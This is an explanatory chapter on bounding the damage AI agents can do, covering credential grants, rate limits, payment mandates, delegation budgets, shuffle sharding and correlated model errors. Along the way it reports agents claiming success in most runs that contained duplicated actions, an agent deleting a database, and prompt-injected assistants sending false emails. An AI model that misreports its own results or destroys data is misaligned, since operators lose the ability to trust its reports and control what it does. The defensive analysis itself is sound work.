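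Microsoft attaches an agent identity's credentials to a "blueprint", a template from which a company can create many agents. The identity has no password or key of its own. Each agent can also have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it. If a company creates 1,000 agents from one blueprint, an administrator can keep them all from logging in by disabling the blueprint. But agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint, so one excessive grant to it can give all 1,000 too much access. Somebody who stole the blueprint's credentials could presumably obtain tokens for any of them.

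Microsoft issues tokens to a company's agent identity only in the directory where the company created it. This keeps the agent out of other companies' Microsoft systems. It also means the agent can't use that identity to log in at a timber supplier with its own login system.

### Reach in other companies' systems

The software firm can open another AWS account, but it can't create one in the supplier's ordering system. To use that system, the agent needs a grant, which is permission to act on someone's behalf, and the supplier decides which grants are available. Google Cloud lists several methods an agent may have to use with outside services. Some services support OAuth 2.0, a standard under which the service issues a token for particular permissions, or "scopes". Others require a fixed key, or even a plain password, which Google advises against.

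If the mail provider has separate scopes for reading and sending, the workshop can deny the assistant permission to send. At a supplier without scopes, the nearest equivalent to a separate cloud account would be a second customer account that only the assistant uses, with a low credit limit. This would be a good bound because the supplier would refuse any order above the limit, but the supplier has to agree to the arrangement.

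Permissions combine in opposite ways inside and outside an organisation. Inside, another layer of policy can only take actions away, since the user needs approval from every layer. Outside, another grant adds actions. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the sets of actions an agent can take at *n* companies, its reach is their union:

*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₙ

A cap at one company doesn't shrink the sets at the others. Even the union of the sets is an underestimate, because an agent that can read in one system and write in another can carry data between them. Five systems have 5 × 4 = 20 routes from one to another, and a sixth adds ten more. No company can see a whole route. The accounting service sees only an authorised login reading a customer list, and the mail provider sees only the workshop sending a message.

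Only the operator has all the agent's grants in one place, so it has to control their combined use. AWS's AgentCore keeps them in a token vault designed to release a credential only to the combination of agent and user that obtained it. AWS says this extra protection is necessary against malicious or misbehaving agent code. Google also offers a setup in which a gateway decrypts the user's credential and the agent never has access to it. A hijacked agent then can't steal the credential, though it may still be able to send harmful requests through the gateway. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single actor can ensure an agent's security. That applies here because the operator can't add a scope the supplier doesn't offer, and the supplier can't see the agent's other grants.

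### One agent and many tenants

The problem is larger for the software firm than for any one workshop. Each workshop is a separate tenant at the mail provider, which keeps their mail apart. If all 1,000 workshops let the firm's assistant use five services each, the firm has 5,000 grants to look after. An agent with access to two workshops' grants can read mail in one and send it from the other. The mail provider's isolation doesn't block this even when it works correctly, because each request carries a valid token for the right tenant. Such a collection of grants is a valuable target for attackers. In 2025, attackers who stole tokens from the chat agent Salesloft Drift exposed data at hundreds of companies.

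A vault prevents this mixing only if each request carries the correct identity. AWS accepts a signed token from the user's login service, and checks its signature, issuer and expiry date. It also accepts a user identifier that the firm's software supplies as text, without such checks, but recommends this only for development or for companies that have already verified the user. If a bug in the firm's software attached workshop 413's identifier to a request from workshop 412, the vault could release the wrong workshop's credential. Signed tokens make that much less likely, and the firm can require them without asking any outside company.

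### The agent's permissions or the user's

An agent can act under its own identity or inherit the permissions of the person it works for. AWS recommends using the person's permissions when the agent acts for a specific user, and the agent's own when it works independently.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent inherits a user's permissions. The user signs in to an application and consents, and the agent then exchanges the user's token for a new one that records the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. The agent can't exceed the user's permissions, so while it works for workshop 412 it has only workshop 412's access, and it doesn't need standing access to everybody's data.

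But the user may have broad permissions. A workshop's owner can change the firm's bank details and delete its accounts, so an assistant with the owner's full login could do both, even if its task was only to look up a delivery date. Amazon cited an engineer's overly broad permissions as a cause of an outage that involved its coding agent Kiro.

An agent with its own identity can have far fewer permissions than the owner, but it may then do things for other people that they couldn't do themselves. Suppose the assistant can pay invoices and the apprentice can send it messages. The apprentice has no access to the company card, yet can now ask for a payment. Security engineers call a program that somebody misuses in this way a confused deputy. AWS advises operators to give an agent's role no more privileges than the people who can invoke it. If those people have the permission sets *U*₁ to *U*ₘ,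 the agent should have at most the permissions they all share:

*U*₁ ∩ *U*₂ ∩ … ∩ *U*ₘ

In the workshop, the shared permissions exclude payments, so the owner would need a second agent to make them. The rule is safe, but it lets an agent do less as more people use it. Prompt injection makes this worse, because anyone whose email the assistant reads can influence it. A stranger has no permissions at the workshop, so the rule, applied literally, would leave a mail-reading assistant with none.

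A better approach would combine the two and allow only actions that both the user and the agent have permission to take. The providers' tools partly support this within their own clouds, because an operator can cap the agent's permissions and have it act for one user at a time. At the timber supplier, the assistant's orders may arrive under the owner's login. The supplier then can't set a lower limit for the assistant or tell its orders from the owner's. To stop the assistant, the owner has to change a password that the rest of the workshop may also use.

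Telling agents from people can take work even inside one provider's systems. Microsoft's Graph activity logs label some agents' requests as coming from applications and others as coming from users, so an investigator has to check the sign-in logs to find out which requests came from agents. Google's logs show both the agent and the user when an agent acts for a user.

The workshop should therefore take a second login if the supplier will issue one, even if it has the same permissions as the first. The workshop should also give the assistant its own mailbox for orders and deliveries, and no access to the owner's. Password resets for the accounting service would then go only to the owner, so the assistant could not use them to get into the accounts. The mail provider would enforce that separation, as it does between any two mailboxes. The assistant could still order 400 boards through its own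 login.

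## Quotas and rate limits

A separate login determines whether the assistant may order boards, but not how many or how quickly. Cloud providers use quotas to cap how much of a resource an account may use, or how fast.

### Service quotas

AWS gives each account default quotas for every service. Most apply region by region, so an account that has used up its server quota in Ireland can still start servers in Virginia. Others, such as the limit on the number of roles (sets of permissions that programs can take on), apply to the whole account. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* counts about 250 services with quotas and roughly 3,000 named quotas per region.

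Customers can ask AWS to raise some quotas, but others are fixed. AWS may grant a request in full, in part or not at all, and an increase can take a couple of days. Because AWS enforces the quotas, even an agent with every permission in an account can't raise one by itself. But it could request an increase from the command line, so an operator should withhold that permission too.

### The token bucket

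AWS uses a method called the token bucket to limit how fast customers can send requests. Each account has a bucket of tokens for each type of request, and every request uses one token. *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, in the edition for AWS's Chinese regions, gives the limits for EC2, the service that rents out servers. The bucket for requests to list a customer's reserved physical machines holds 100 tokens and gains 20 a second. A customer can send 100 of these requests in one second and then 20 a second indefinitely. If the customer pauses, an empty bucket refills in five seconds and then stops gaining tokens, so the customer can't save up for a bigger burst.

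One request can affect many servers, so for some actions AWS uses a second token bucket to limit the number of servers affected. An account can launch 1,000 servers at once, in one request or several, and two a second after that. It can terminate 1,000 at once and then 20 a second.

When a bucket is empty, AWS refuses the request with an error. AWS's software development kits (SDKs) then retry automatically, and AWS recommends increasingly long pauses between attempts. A rate limit therefore mostly delays requests. An agent trying to launch 5,000 servers can launch them all in about 33 minutes if it keeps retrying and no other quota stops it.

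### The most an agent can do before it stops

The delay is useful if somebody stops the agent in the meantime. Let *b* be the size of the bucket, *r* the refill rate and *T* the time to halt, which runs from the first harmful action until the agent can no longer act. At the first harmful action the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and at most *rT* more arrive before the agent stops. Each action uses one token, so the number of actions *N* satisfies

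*N* ≤ *b* + *rT*

If no single action can do more harm than *h*, the total harm is at most

(*b* + *rT*) × *h*

The time to halt includes the time it takes somebody to notice, which may be most of it. Once *T* is longer than *b*/*r*, which is 50 seconds for terminating servers, the refill allows more requests than the burst. A company with enough servers could lose 73,000 of them if it took an hour to react, 72,000 of them because of the refill.

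Outgoing email is well suited to such a limit. Suppose the workshop's assistant can send 20 emails at once and then 10 an hour. If a hidden instruction makes it send customers false delivery dates and the owner shuts it off after three hours, it will have sent at most 50 emails. If each costs the workshop no more than $20 in phone calls and discounts, the loss is at most $1,000. Without the limit, the assistant could have emailed all 2,000 people in the address book within minutes.

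For this to work, the mail system has to count recipients, since one email can go to 2,000 addresses. AWS avoids the same problem by counting each server against the limit. The limit also works only if no single email can cause more than $20 of damage. An email with the whole customer list attached could cost more than the other 49 together.

Small payments work similarly. Suppose the company card declines anything over $50 and allows five payments at once, then one an hour. If a fault starts at six in the evening and the owner finds it at eight the next morning, the loss is at most $950. If it starts at six on Friday evening and isn't found until eight on Monday morning, the loss could reach $3,350. Setting the refill to zero turns the bucket into a fixed budget, which caps the loss at $250 however long it takes to halt the assistant. But once that budget is spent, the assistant can't pay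 for anything more until somebody tops it up.

| Action | Burst | Refill | Time to halt | Most actions | Worst single action | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email with a false date | 20 | 10 an hour | 3 hours | 50 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Card payment | 5 | 1 an hour | 14 hours | 19 | $50 | $950 |
| Deleting the order database | 1 | None | Any | 1 | Loss of every order | Loss of every order |

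The last row shows where the method fails. If the assistant can delete the workshop's order database with one call, the strictest limit short of a ban, a single token with no refill, still allows the deletion. A quick reaction doesn't help either, because the agent in the case Jarmak cites reportedly needed nine seconds.

A limit could still help if the database counted deleted records instead of calls. Otherwise the operator has to reduce *h*, by withholding the permission or by keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. Leaks pose the same problem, because one request may return every customer's address, and backups can't undo a leak.

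### What cloud quotas are for

AWS limits EC2 requests to help the service perform well and to share it fairly among customers. Its quotas also protect services from abuse and keep customers from accidentally setting up more than they need. AWS recommends that engineers who build their own services use load tests to find how many requests a service can process, and refuse any beyond that number.

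AWS lets a customer terminate servers ten times as fast as it can launch them, probably because launching uses capacity that others may want and terminating frees it. The difference helps when an agent launches servers out of control, because engineers can remove 20 a second while the agent adds two. But the termination limit gives most customers almost no protection when an agent is destroying servers, since anyone with 1,000 or fewer in a region could lose them all in the first burst.

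A mail provider's limits can fail to address the workshop's problem in the same way. A cap of 2,000 messages a day might protect the provider's machines and still let the assistant misinform every customer. That would harm the workshop and its customers, who have no say in the cap. A provider's limit accounts for harm to third parties only to the extent that the harm also affects the provider, as when spam leads other mail services to block the provider's messages.

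Cloud customers also tend to see quotas as obstacles. AWS recommends setting alarms for when usage approaches a quota and having a procedure to raise the quota in time, because a service that reaches its quota may slow down or stop. This is sound advice for a web shop with growing sales, but automating the increases for an agent's account would be a mistake, because the limit would rise just when the agent was using more than anyone expected.

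An agent can use up the request allowance that engineers need to intervene. AWS counts requests from all of an account's users together, so an agent shutting down servers in a loop draws on the same allowance as engineers trying to shut servers down. Giving the agent its own account avoids this.

### Limits that add up

Suppose an agent can act in *m* systems, each with its own burst, refill rate and worst single action. Even if every company enforces its limit perfectly, the harm is bounded only by the sum:

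(*b*₁ + *r*₁*T*)*h*₁ + (*b*₂ + *r*₂*T*)*h*₂ + … + (*b*ₘ + *r*ₘ*T*)*h*ₘ

The workshop might have a card limit of $2,000 a month, $3,000 of credit at the timber supplier and $500 at the parcel carrier. An assistant that goes wrong at all three can spend $5,500 in a month without exceeding any limit. Each company tracks only its own limit, so nobody counts the total unless every call passes through one gateway.

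The same thing happens within AWS alone, because it limits requests separately in each region. An agent with permission to use ten regions can launch 10,000 servers at once, unless a quota on running servers stops it first. Separate accounts multiply the allowance again because each has its own quotas.

A gateway doesn't automatically solve this, because it may also keep separate counts. HKU SPACE's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes a rule for AWS's gateway that allows 10 requests a second to any target without a rule of its own. In the example, the rule covers four targets, each with its own bucket, so together they can receive 40 requests a second, four times what an operator would expect if they mistook the rule for a limit on the total.

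Dakota, a payment provider, restricts the addition of payees to its rules for agents. When each payee has a separate budget, adding one increases the total an agent can spend, even though nobody has changed an approved amount. Dakota therefore accepts a new payee only if the rule also caps the amount or number of payments across all payees. Replacing a payee counts as an addition because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

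Payments are easy to add together, but a gateway that also covers mail and calendars needs a common unit of harm, such as the estimated losses in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared account. An operator without such a gateway can instead set separate limits that add up to no more than it can afford to lose. If the workshop can bear a loss of $3,000, it might ask for limits of $1,000 on the card, $1,700 at the supplier and $300 at the carrier. These limits need no shared counter and cap the total loss whichever accounts the assistant uses, but they can block legitimate orders that the total would allow. An order for $2,000 would fail even if the card had not been used all month. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, splitting the $250,000 tolerance equally among fifty agents would have left each with $5,000, a tenth of what it could spend on a single order.

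### Payment caps that the other side enforces

Payment companies have begun to offer caps designed for agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is based on "mandates", which are signed permissions to buy or pay. A user who won't be present for the purchase signs an "open" mandate that sets limits, on a screen that no language model controls. The agent later fills in a particular purchase and signs it with its own key. The merchant checks the purchase against the limits, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the payment, as does the card network if one is involved. Ordinary code must do these checks, even at companies that use AI for the rest of the sale.

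AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set, including an amount range, a list of payees and a date range. For repeated payments, the user can also set a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. In one example, the agent can spend up to $200 at a single merchant within an hour.

The workshop could sign a mandate for monthly payments to the timber supplier of at most $600 each and $5,000 in total. At $10 a board, the mistaken order for 400 boards would cost $4,000. That exceeds the $600 limit, so the payment fails whether the assistant misread the number or a stranger planted it in an email. The total budget doesn't refill, so the loss under this mandate can't exceed $5,000 even if nobody checks the account for a year.

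AP2 keeps a separate running total for each mandate, so a user who signs three mandates of $5,000 has risked $15,000. For one-off purchases, the shopping agent must not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent may ignore this rule, which then protects the user only if one of the companies remembers the mandate and refuses it. The protocol does not yet cover passing a mandate from one agent to another. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, and a company that read dollars as cents, or the reverse, would be off by a factor of 100.

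These terms may change. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for login standards, announced that it would develop standards for agents' payments based on AP2, which Google contributed, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

*Process payment credentials from an agent*, by the payment company Stripe, describes a narrower limit called a "shared payment token", which is still in private preview. The token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. The seller never gets the card number, and the agent's side can revoke the token at any time. The token stops a dishonest seller from charging more than the agreed price. But the agent's side sets the maximum, so a hijacked assistant that can issue tokens itself could issue a larger one.

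Somebody other than the agent has to set the limit. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a system where the agent requests a one-time card or token and the user approves the request in a separate app. At launch, users had to approve every request, which may not protect them well if they approve as readily as the coding-agent users who accepted 93% of requests. Stripe planned to let users set spending limits instead.

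Visa and Mastercard tokens for agents are broader. A Stripe executive quoted in American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes them as "scoped to the customer's intent" and usable at any seller that accepts agents' payments. Such a token limits the loss only if somebody has set a spending cap based on that intent.

These caps probably appeared in payments first because payment companies deal with fraud and disputes every day. AP2's mandates and receipts also serve as evidence when a customer contests a charge. A mail provider has much less reason to build a cap on false delivery dates. Payment caps also limit only money, so the assistant can stay within its $600 and still buy the wrong wood, then email customers about tables that won't arrive.

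### A damage budget for a chain of agents

An agent can also hand parts of its task to other agents, which may not be subject to its limits. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a damage budget that passes down the chain of delegation, enforced by software outside the model. The chain begins with a person, *p*₀, whose agent *p*₁ may pass work to *p*₂, and so on. Each agent *p*ᵢ has a set *R*ᵢ of resources it may use, which can't contain anything its parent lacked. It has a budget ceiling *β*ᵢ no higher than its parent's. It also inherits the amount its parent has already spent, so its own spending *c*ᵢ starts from there. Every resource *x* carries a damage score between 0 and 1. Muruaga defines an agent's maximal blast radius as the resources that it may use and can still afford:

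*BR*ᵢ = { *x* in *R*ᵢ : score(*x*) ≤ *β*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ }

The theorem states that *BR*ᵢ is always contained in *BR*ᵢ₋₁, so the blast radius never grows from one agent to the next. This holds because a child's permitted resources are a subset of its parent's, and its remaining budget is no larger, since the ceiling can only fall and the inherited spending can only rise. Anything within the child's remaining budget is therefore also within its parent's.

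Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document, 0.72 for a customer record, 0.78 for an external email and 0.88 for a production database. Suppose the workshop's assistant has a ceiling of 1 and changes one calendar entry. That leaves 0.86, which is enough for an external email but not for the database. The assistant then starts a sub-agent, whose ceiling is by default 70% of its parent's, or 0.70. The 0.14 already used counts against that ceiling, so the sub-agent has 0.56 left. It can edit a shared document but can't send an external email.

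The theorem holds for any scores that stay the same along the chain, so it can't show that the scores match the harm. The organisation that deploys the agents has to choose the scores. Muruaga's default formula gives 40% of the weight to how many people or systems an action affects, 40% to how hard it is to undo and 20% to how sensitive the data is. In the illustrative scores, the production database scores only 13% higher than a single external email, and few companies would consider those losses so similar. An operator can pick better numbers for its own database, but it has to guess for things in a bank's or supplier's system.

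The blast radius may also stay the same at every step of delegation, as Muruaga acknowledges, because an agent can pass on everything it has. Muruaga adds that the default 70% rule makes the blast radius strictly smaller at each step. The rule does lower the ceiling each time, but the set of resources within reach may not shrink. For example, if a sub-agent may use only the calendar, any single entry still fits under its ceiling when the ceiling drops from 1 to 0.7.

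A larger gap opens when one agent starts several others. Each sub-agent inherits what the assistant has spent, but the definition does not count one sub-agent's spending against its siblings' budgets. Five sub-agents with 0.56 each could spend 2.8 in total, although the assistant had only 0.86 left when it started them. The theorem still holds along each of the five chains. An operator could close the gap by making all the agents in a session draw on one counter. The operator would also have to limit the number of sessions, because each session starts with a new budget.

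Muruaga tested the whole system by inserting an attacker's tool call into agents' work, as if the model had already been hijacked. Across four simulated workplaces, the success rate of attacks that sent data out fell from 75–100% to zero. The completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky steps. These results provide little evidence about the damage budget, because bans on combinations of actions and checks against the declared task did most of the blocking. In another benchmark, 60.4% of 510 attacks that did direct harm still succeeded, because each needed only one permitted action.

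### A price on extra permissions

Parkinson and colleagues apply the token bucket to permissions. Under their proposal, "elastic least privilege", the agent pays for every minute that it holds a borrowed permission. In their worked example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The cost per minute is

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*w*ₙ)

where each *w* is the weight of a borrowed permission and each *h*, here a surcharge, starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the agent has come to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change things outside. An agent with one of these pays 1.5 times the basic price and an agent with two pays three times. The component that issues credentials refuses the third at any price.

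The agent can see the prices and return permissions early. To fix a failing build, it might borrow read access at 1.5 units a minute to study the code, add write access once it knew the fix, and return both when it finished. That would use 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start. Parkinson and colleagues mainly want to find out whether real models would respond to prices like this.

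The guarantee doesn't depend on the answer. Let *e* be the total weight of the permissions an agent has borrowed at a given moment. Added up over a period of length *T*, it obeys

∫ *e* d*t* ≤ *b* + *rT* + Δ

where *b* is the budget at the start, *r* its refill rate and Δ any extra that the owner approves. This is the bound on actions again, with permission-minutes in place of actions. With the example's budget of 600 units and refill of 5 a minute, an agent could use at most 900 units in an hour. The inequality alone would let it read all 50 of the example's repositories for 18 minutes each. The surcharges would stop it sooner, but the stated guarantee doesn't rely on them.

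Copying a repository may take only seconds, so time is a poor measure of damage. Parkinson and colleagues accept that their bound "limits exposure rather than harm". They would either forbid permissions whose misuse is irreversible or require approval for each use.

Unlike Muruaga's definition, this one requires all sub-agents to share their parent's budget, so an agent can't increase its allowance by starting more of them. However, one hijacked sub-agent can use up the whole budget and stop the others' work. That risk seems acceptable for most office tasks, since an owner can restore a budget more easily than take back a leaked file.

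The guarantee also assumes that the agent can act only through the credential issuer. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption. A password stored inside a tool, for example, is not counted. If the timber supplier has one login for everything, lending it to the assistant for only 20 minutes at a time gives little protection, because the assistant can order 400 boards in a few seconds.

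## Shuffle sharding and the independence of failures

A quota does little against a request that crashes any server that handles it, because a few such requests are enough to cause an outage. Cells confine the damage to one cell's customers, but those may still be a tenth of all customers. Shuffle sharding assigns each customer a random combination of servers, so that few customers share all the same servers. Far fewer customers can then lose service than if a whole cell failed, usually at no extra cost.

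### How shuffle sharding works

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method with eight servers, which it calls workers. If every worker serves every customer, one customer's harmful requests can bring down all eight, because the remaining workers take over the requests each time one fails. If engineers instead divide the workers into four fixed pairs and assign each customer to a pair, the same customer can bring down only one pair, and a quarter of customers lose service.

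Shuffle sharding assigns each customer two of eight workers at random, which gives 8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 possible pairs. A customer who crashes workers 1 and 4 cuts off only the customers who have that same pair, on average one in 28, or 3.6%. A customer with workers 1 and 8 loses worker 1 but can still use worker 8.

In general, if there are *N* workers and each customer gets *k* of them, the number of combinations is

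C(*N*, *k*) = *N*! ÷ (*k*! × (*N* − *k*)!)

An older AWS post, *Shuffle Sharding*, gives 56 pairs for the same eight workers because it counts "1 then 4" and "4 then 1" separately. For the same reason, it puts the share of customers affected at 1 in 1,680, instead of the correct 1 in 70, when each customer has four of the eight workers.

Amazon invented the method for Route 53, its service for translating domain names into internet addresses. Attackers often flood such services with traffic to take a particular website offline. Buying enough filtering equipment to protect every domain would have cost Amazon tens of millions of dollars, so its engineers instead set up 2,048 virtual name servers and gave each domain four of them, which allows about 730 billion combinations. They ensured that no two domains share more than two servers. If an attack overwhelms all four of one domain's servers,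 every other domain still has at least two, and Amazon can move the targeted domain to capacity reserved for attacks.

Random assignment makes a large overlap unlikely but can't rule it out, so Amazon's shuffle-sharding library can check each new combination against all the earlier ones. It can also spread a customer's workers over several availability zones.

### The conditions it needs

Shuffle sharding works only if the workers are interchangeable and the customer's software tries another worker when one fails. The failure must also be caused by one customer's requests. If every worker runs the same faulty release, it makes no difference which two workers a customer is assigned.

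Breakdowns unrelated to a customer's requests involve a different trade-off. Suppose two of the eight workers break at random. With fixed pairs, there is a one in seven chance that the two form a pair, in which case a quarter of customers lose service. With randomly assigned pairs, if all 28 are in use, some customers are certain to lose both workers, but only about 3.6% do. The expected share of customers who lose service is 1/28 in both cases.

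Engineers who store data may prefer losses that are rarer but larger. *DXRAM's Fault-Tolerance Mechanisms Meet High Speed I/O Devices* (2018) summarises a scheme by Cidon and colleagues that limits the number of server combinations holding copies of the same data. In their example of 5,000 servers, this reduced the chance of losing any data from 99.99% to 0.15%, though each loss would be larger. They preferred this because recovering from a loss has a fixed overhead, however little data is missing. Web services usually have no such overhead, since a customer who loses both workers can return once the workers restart.

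### When any contact does harm

When a worker crashes, customers can't use the service for a time, which is an availability failure. A worker that corrupts records causes an integrity failure, and trying another worker doesn't repair the records or undo a leak. For corruption and leaks, the relevant number is the share of customers who have *any* worker in common with the source of the trouble.

Of the 28 pairs, one includes both of the affected workers, 12 include exactly one and 15 include neither. So 13 of 28 pairs, or 46%, touch at least one affected worker, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. The general formula is

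1 − C(*N* − *k*, *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *k*)

| Arrangement | Customers who share every affected worker | Customers who share at least one | Average number of workers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 workers, fixed pairs | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 8 workers, random pairs | 3.6% | 46% | 0.5 |
| 8 workers, fixed groups of four | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 8 workers, random groups of four | 1.4% | 98.6% | 2 |
| 2,048 workers, fixed groups of four | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.008 |
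| 2,048 workers, random groups of four | About 1 in 730 billion | 0.8% | 0.008 |

The last column explains the pattern. Two customers share *k*²/*N* workers on average, whether the groups are fixed or random. Shuffle sharding spreads this overlap out without reducing it, so each customer shares a few workers with many others instead of all its workers with a few. This works very well if a customer can manage with one working worker, but badly if a single corrupt worker is enough to do harm.

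A larger pool of workers helps with both kinds of failure. With Route 53's numbers, fewer than 1% of customers would share any worker with the target of an attack, though that is still about four times as many as with fixed groups. Sharing a worker also matters less for Route 53, because the records it serves are mostly public.

### An agent's retries

The workshop's assistant acts at five companies, which aren't interchangeable the way workers are. If the card issuer is down, the mail provider can't make the payment. The workshop could add a second timber supplier, but then the assistant could place bad orders at both. Suppose each of three suppliers has an independent 1% chance of being offline on a given day, and the assistant has a separate 1% chance of making a costly mistake at each. The chance that all three are offline is one in a million, but the chance of at least one mistake is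 about 3%.

Retrying is also riskier for an agent than for someone loading a web page. If a payment request gets no answer, the payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and the confirmation was lost. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem in 25,930 runs with simulated services for billing, mail and other office work. A ledger recorded every action that took effect.

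When the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the original arrived. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent saw no error that would make it check. Li caused the fault in each of these runs, so the rates don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use.

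Li also proves that checking can't solve the problem of late requests unless the agent knows how late a request can be. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually send a missing payment again. If the original arrives after that, there will be two payments.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognize copies of a request and carry it out only once. When every simulated service accepted such keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and agents included a key in nearly all their requests without special instruction. But software that automatically retried failed requests, as many cloud clients do and as shuffle sharding requires, reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents also reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so an operator can't rely on their reports to reveal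 one.

Better models solve part of the problem. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models an error message that didn't reveal whether an action had taken effect. The agents mishandled the error in up to 49.7% of runs, and 41.3% of those produced a duplicate. In about half of the mishandled runs, the app rejected the repeated request. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra completed about as many tasks with the fault as without it. But in this test, agents could check whether the action had taken effect. A check can't settle the outcome of a request still in transit, so preventing a duplicate requires the service to support idempotency keys, and an operator can't add that support to somebody else's system.

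An idempotency key works only at the company that received it. If a payment through one card issuer gets no answer and the assistant pays with a card from another, the second issuer has no record of the first attempt. The second issuer is a useful backup because it is separate from the first, but that separation also means it can't recognise a duplicate payment.

### What an operator can still spread out

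Shuffle sharding does work for services that an agent only consults. Suppose the software firm that runs assistants for 1,000 workshops has eight accounts with model providers, each with its own quota and able to do the work. It could give each workshop a random pair. If one workshop's runaway agent used up both of its quotas, about 36 other workshops would be without a model, compared with about 250 under fixed pairs. Retrying with the other account is safe if the agent hasn't yet acted on an answer, because asking a model for an answer has no outside effects. AWS also suggests shuffle sharding for queues and rate limiters. However, if a workshop's two accounts are with different providers, both companies may see its mail.

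The firm shouldn't use this method for logins that open customers' files. If it had eight such logins and gave each workshop two at random, an agent that misused both of its logins could reach the files of about 464 other workshops. It could reach about 250 if the pairs were fixed, and none if each workshop had a separate login.

### Faults that strike every copy

All these calculations assume that the workers don't fail for a shared reason. A common-cause failure is one fault that strikes several supposedly independent parts at once. Let *c* be the probability of a fault that hits every copy, and let *p* be the probability that a copy fails on its own when there is no such fault. With *n* copies, the chance of total failure is

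*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The chance that all copies fail together never falls below *c*, however many copies there are. If *p* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, one copy fails 1.1% of the time and two copies fail together 0.11% of the time. A third copy lowers that only to 0.1001%. After the second copy, the operator gains more by reducing *c* than by adding copies.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* describes how such faults arise in archives. Copies in different cities may all depend on one licence server or one encryption key that somebody loses. Copies of an agent usually depend on the same model, so an email that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

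The formula treats a common fault as all or nothing, but models can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes this with a model that goes back to Eckhardt and Lee. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that one model makes an error on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that a second model misses it. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

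E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

Here E is the average over all cases, and the covariance is positive when both models tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose 90% of the workshop's orders are clear and neither model gets them wrong. The other 10% are vague, and each model independently fails on one in ten of those. Each model then fails on 1% of all orders. If their failures were independent across all orders, both would fail on one order in 10,000. The true figure is one in 1,000, because all the failures are among the vague orders.

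### Whether different models fail independently

Knight and Leveson tested a similar assumption of independence in 1986 by having 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. They ran a million inputs through each of the 48 programs that passed a first screening. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

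Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and voting is good at overruling a single bad program. Voting did not correct the mistake that many programs shared, which was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle enclosing them. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

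*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study of shared errors between models. It compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

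Those baselines are too low if one wrong answer is more tempting than the rest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this, using 38 models and ten benchmarks. It scores each pair's shared failure from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum) and measures how differently the two models write. The score averaged 0.167 for the least diverse pairs and 0.086 for the most diverse, so choosing dissimilar models may remove about half of the shared failure above chance. The study is observational and did not test whether a team of dissimilar models works better.

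Current leading models also share errors across companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If *ρ* is the average correlation, *n* judges carry about as much information as

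*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, which is 1.4 for these three. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

Other panels had similar trouble. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often did not select it.

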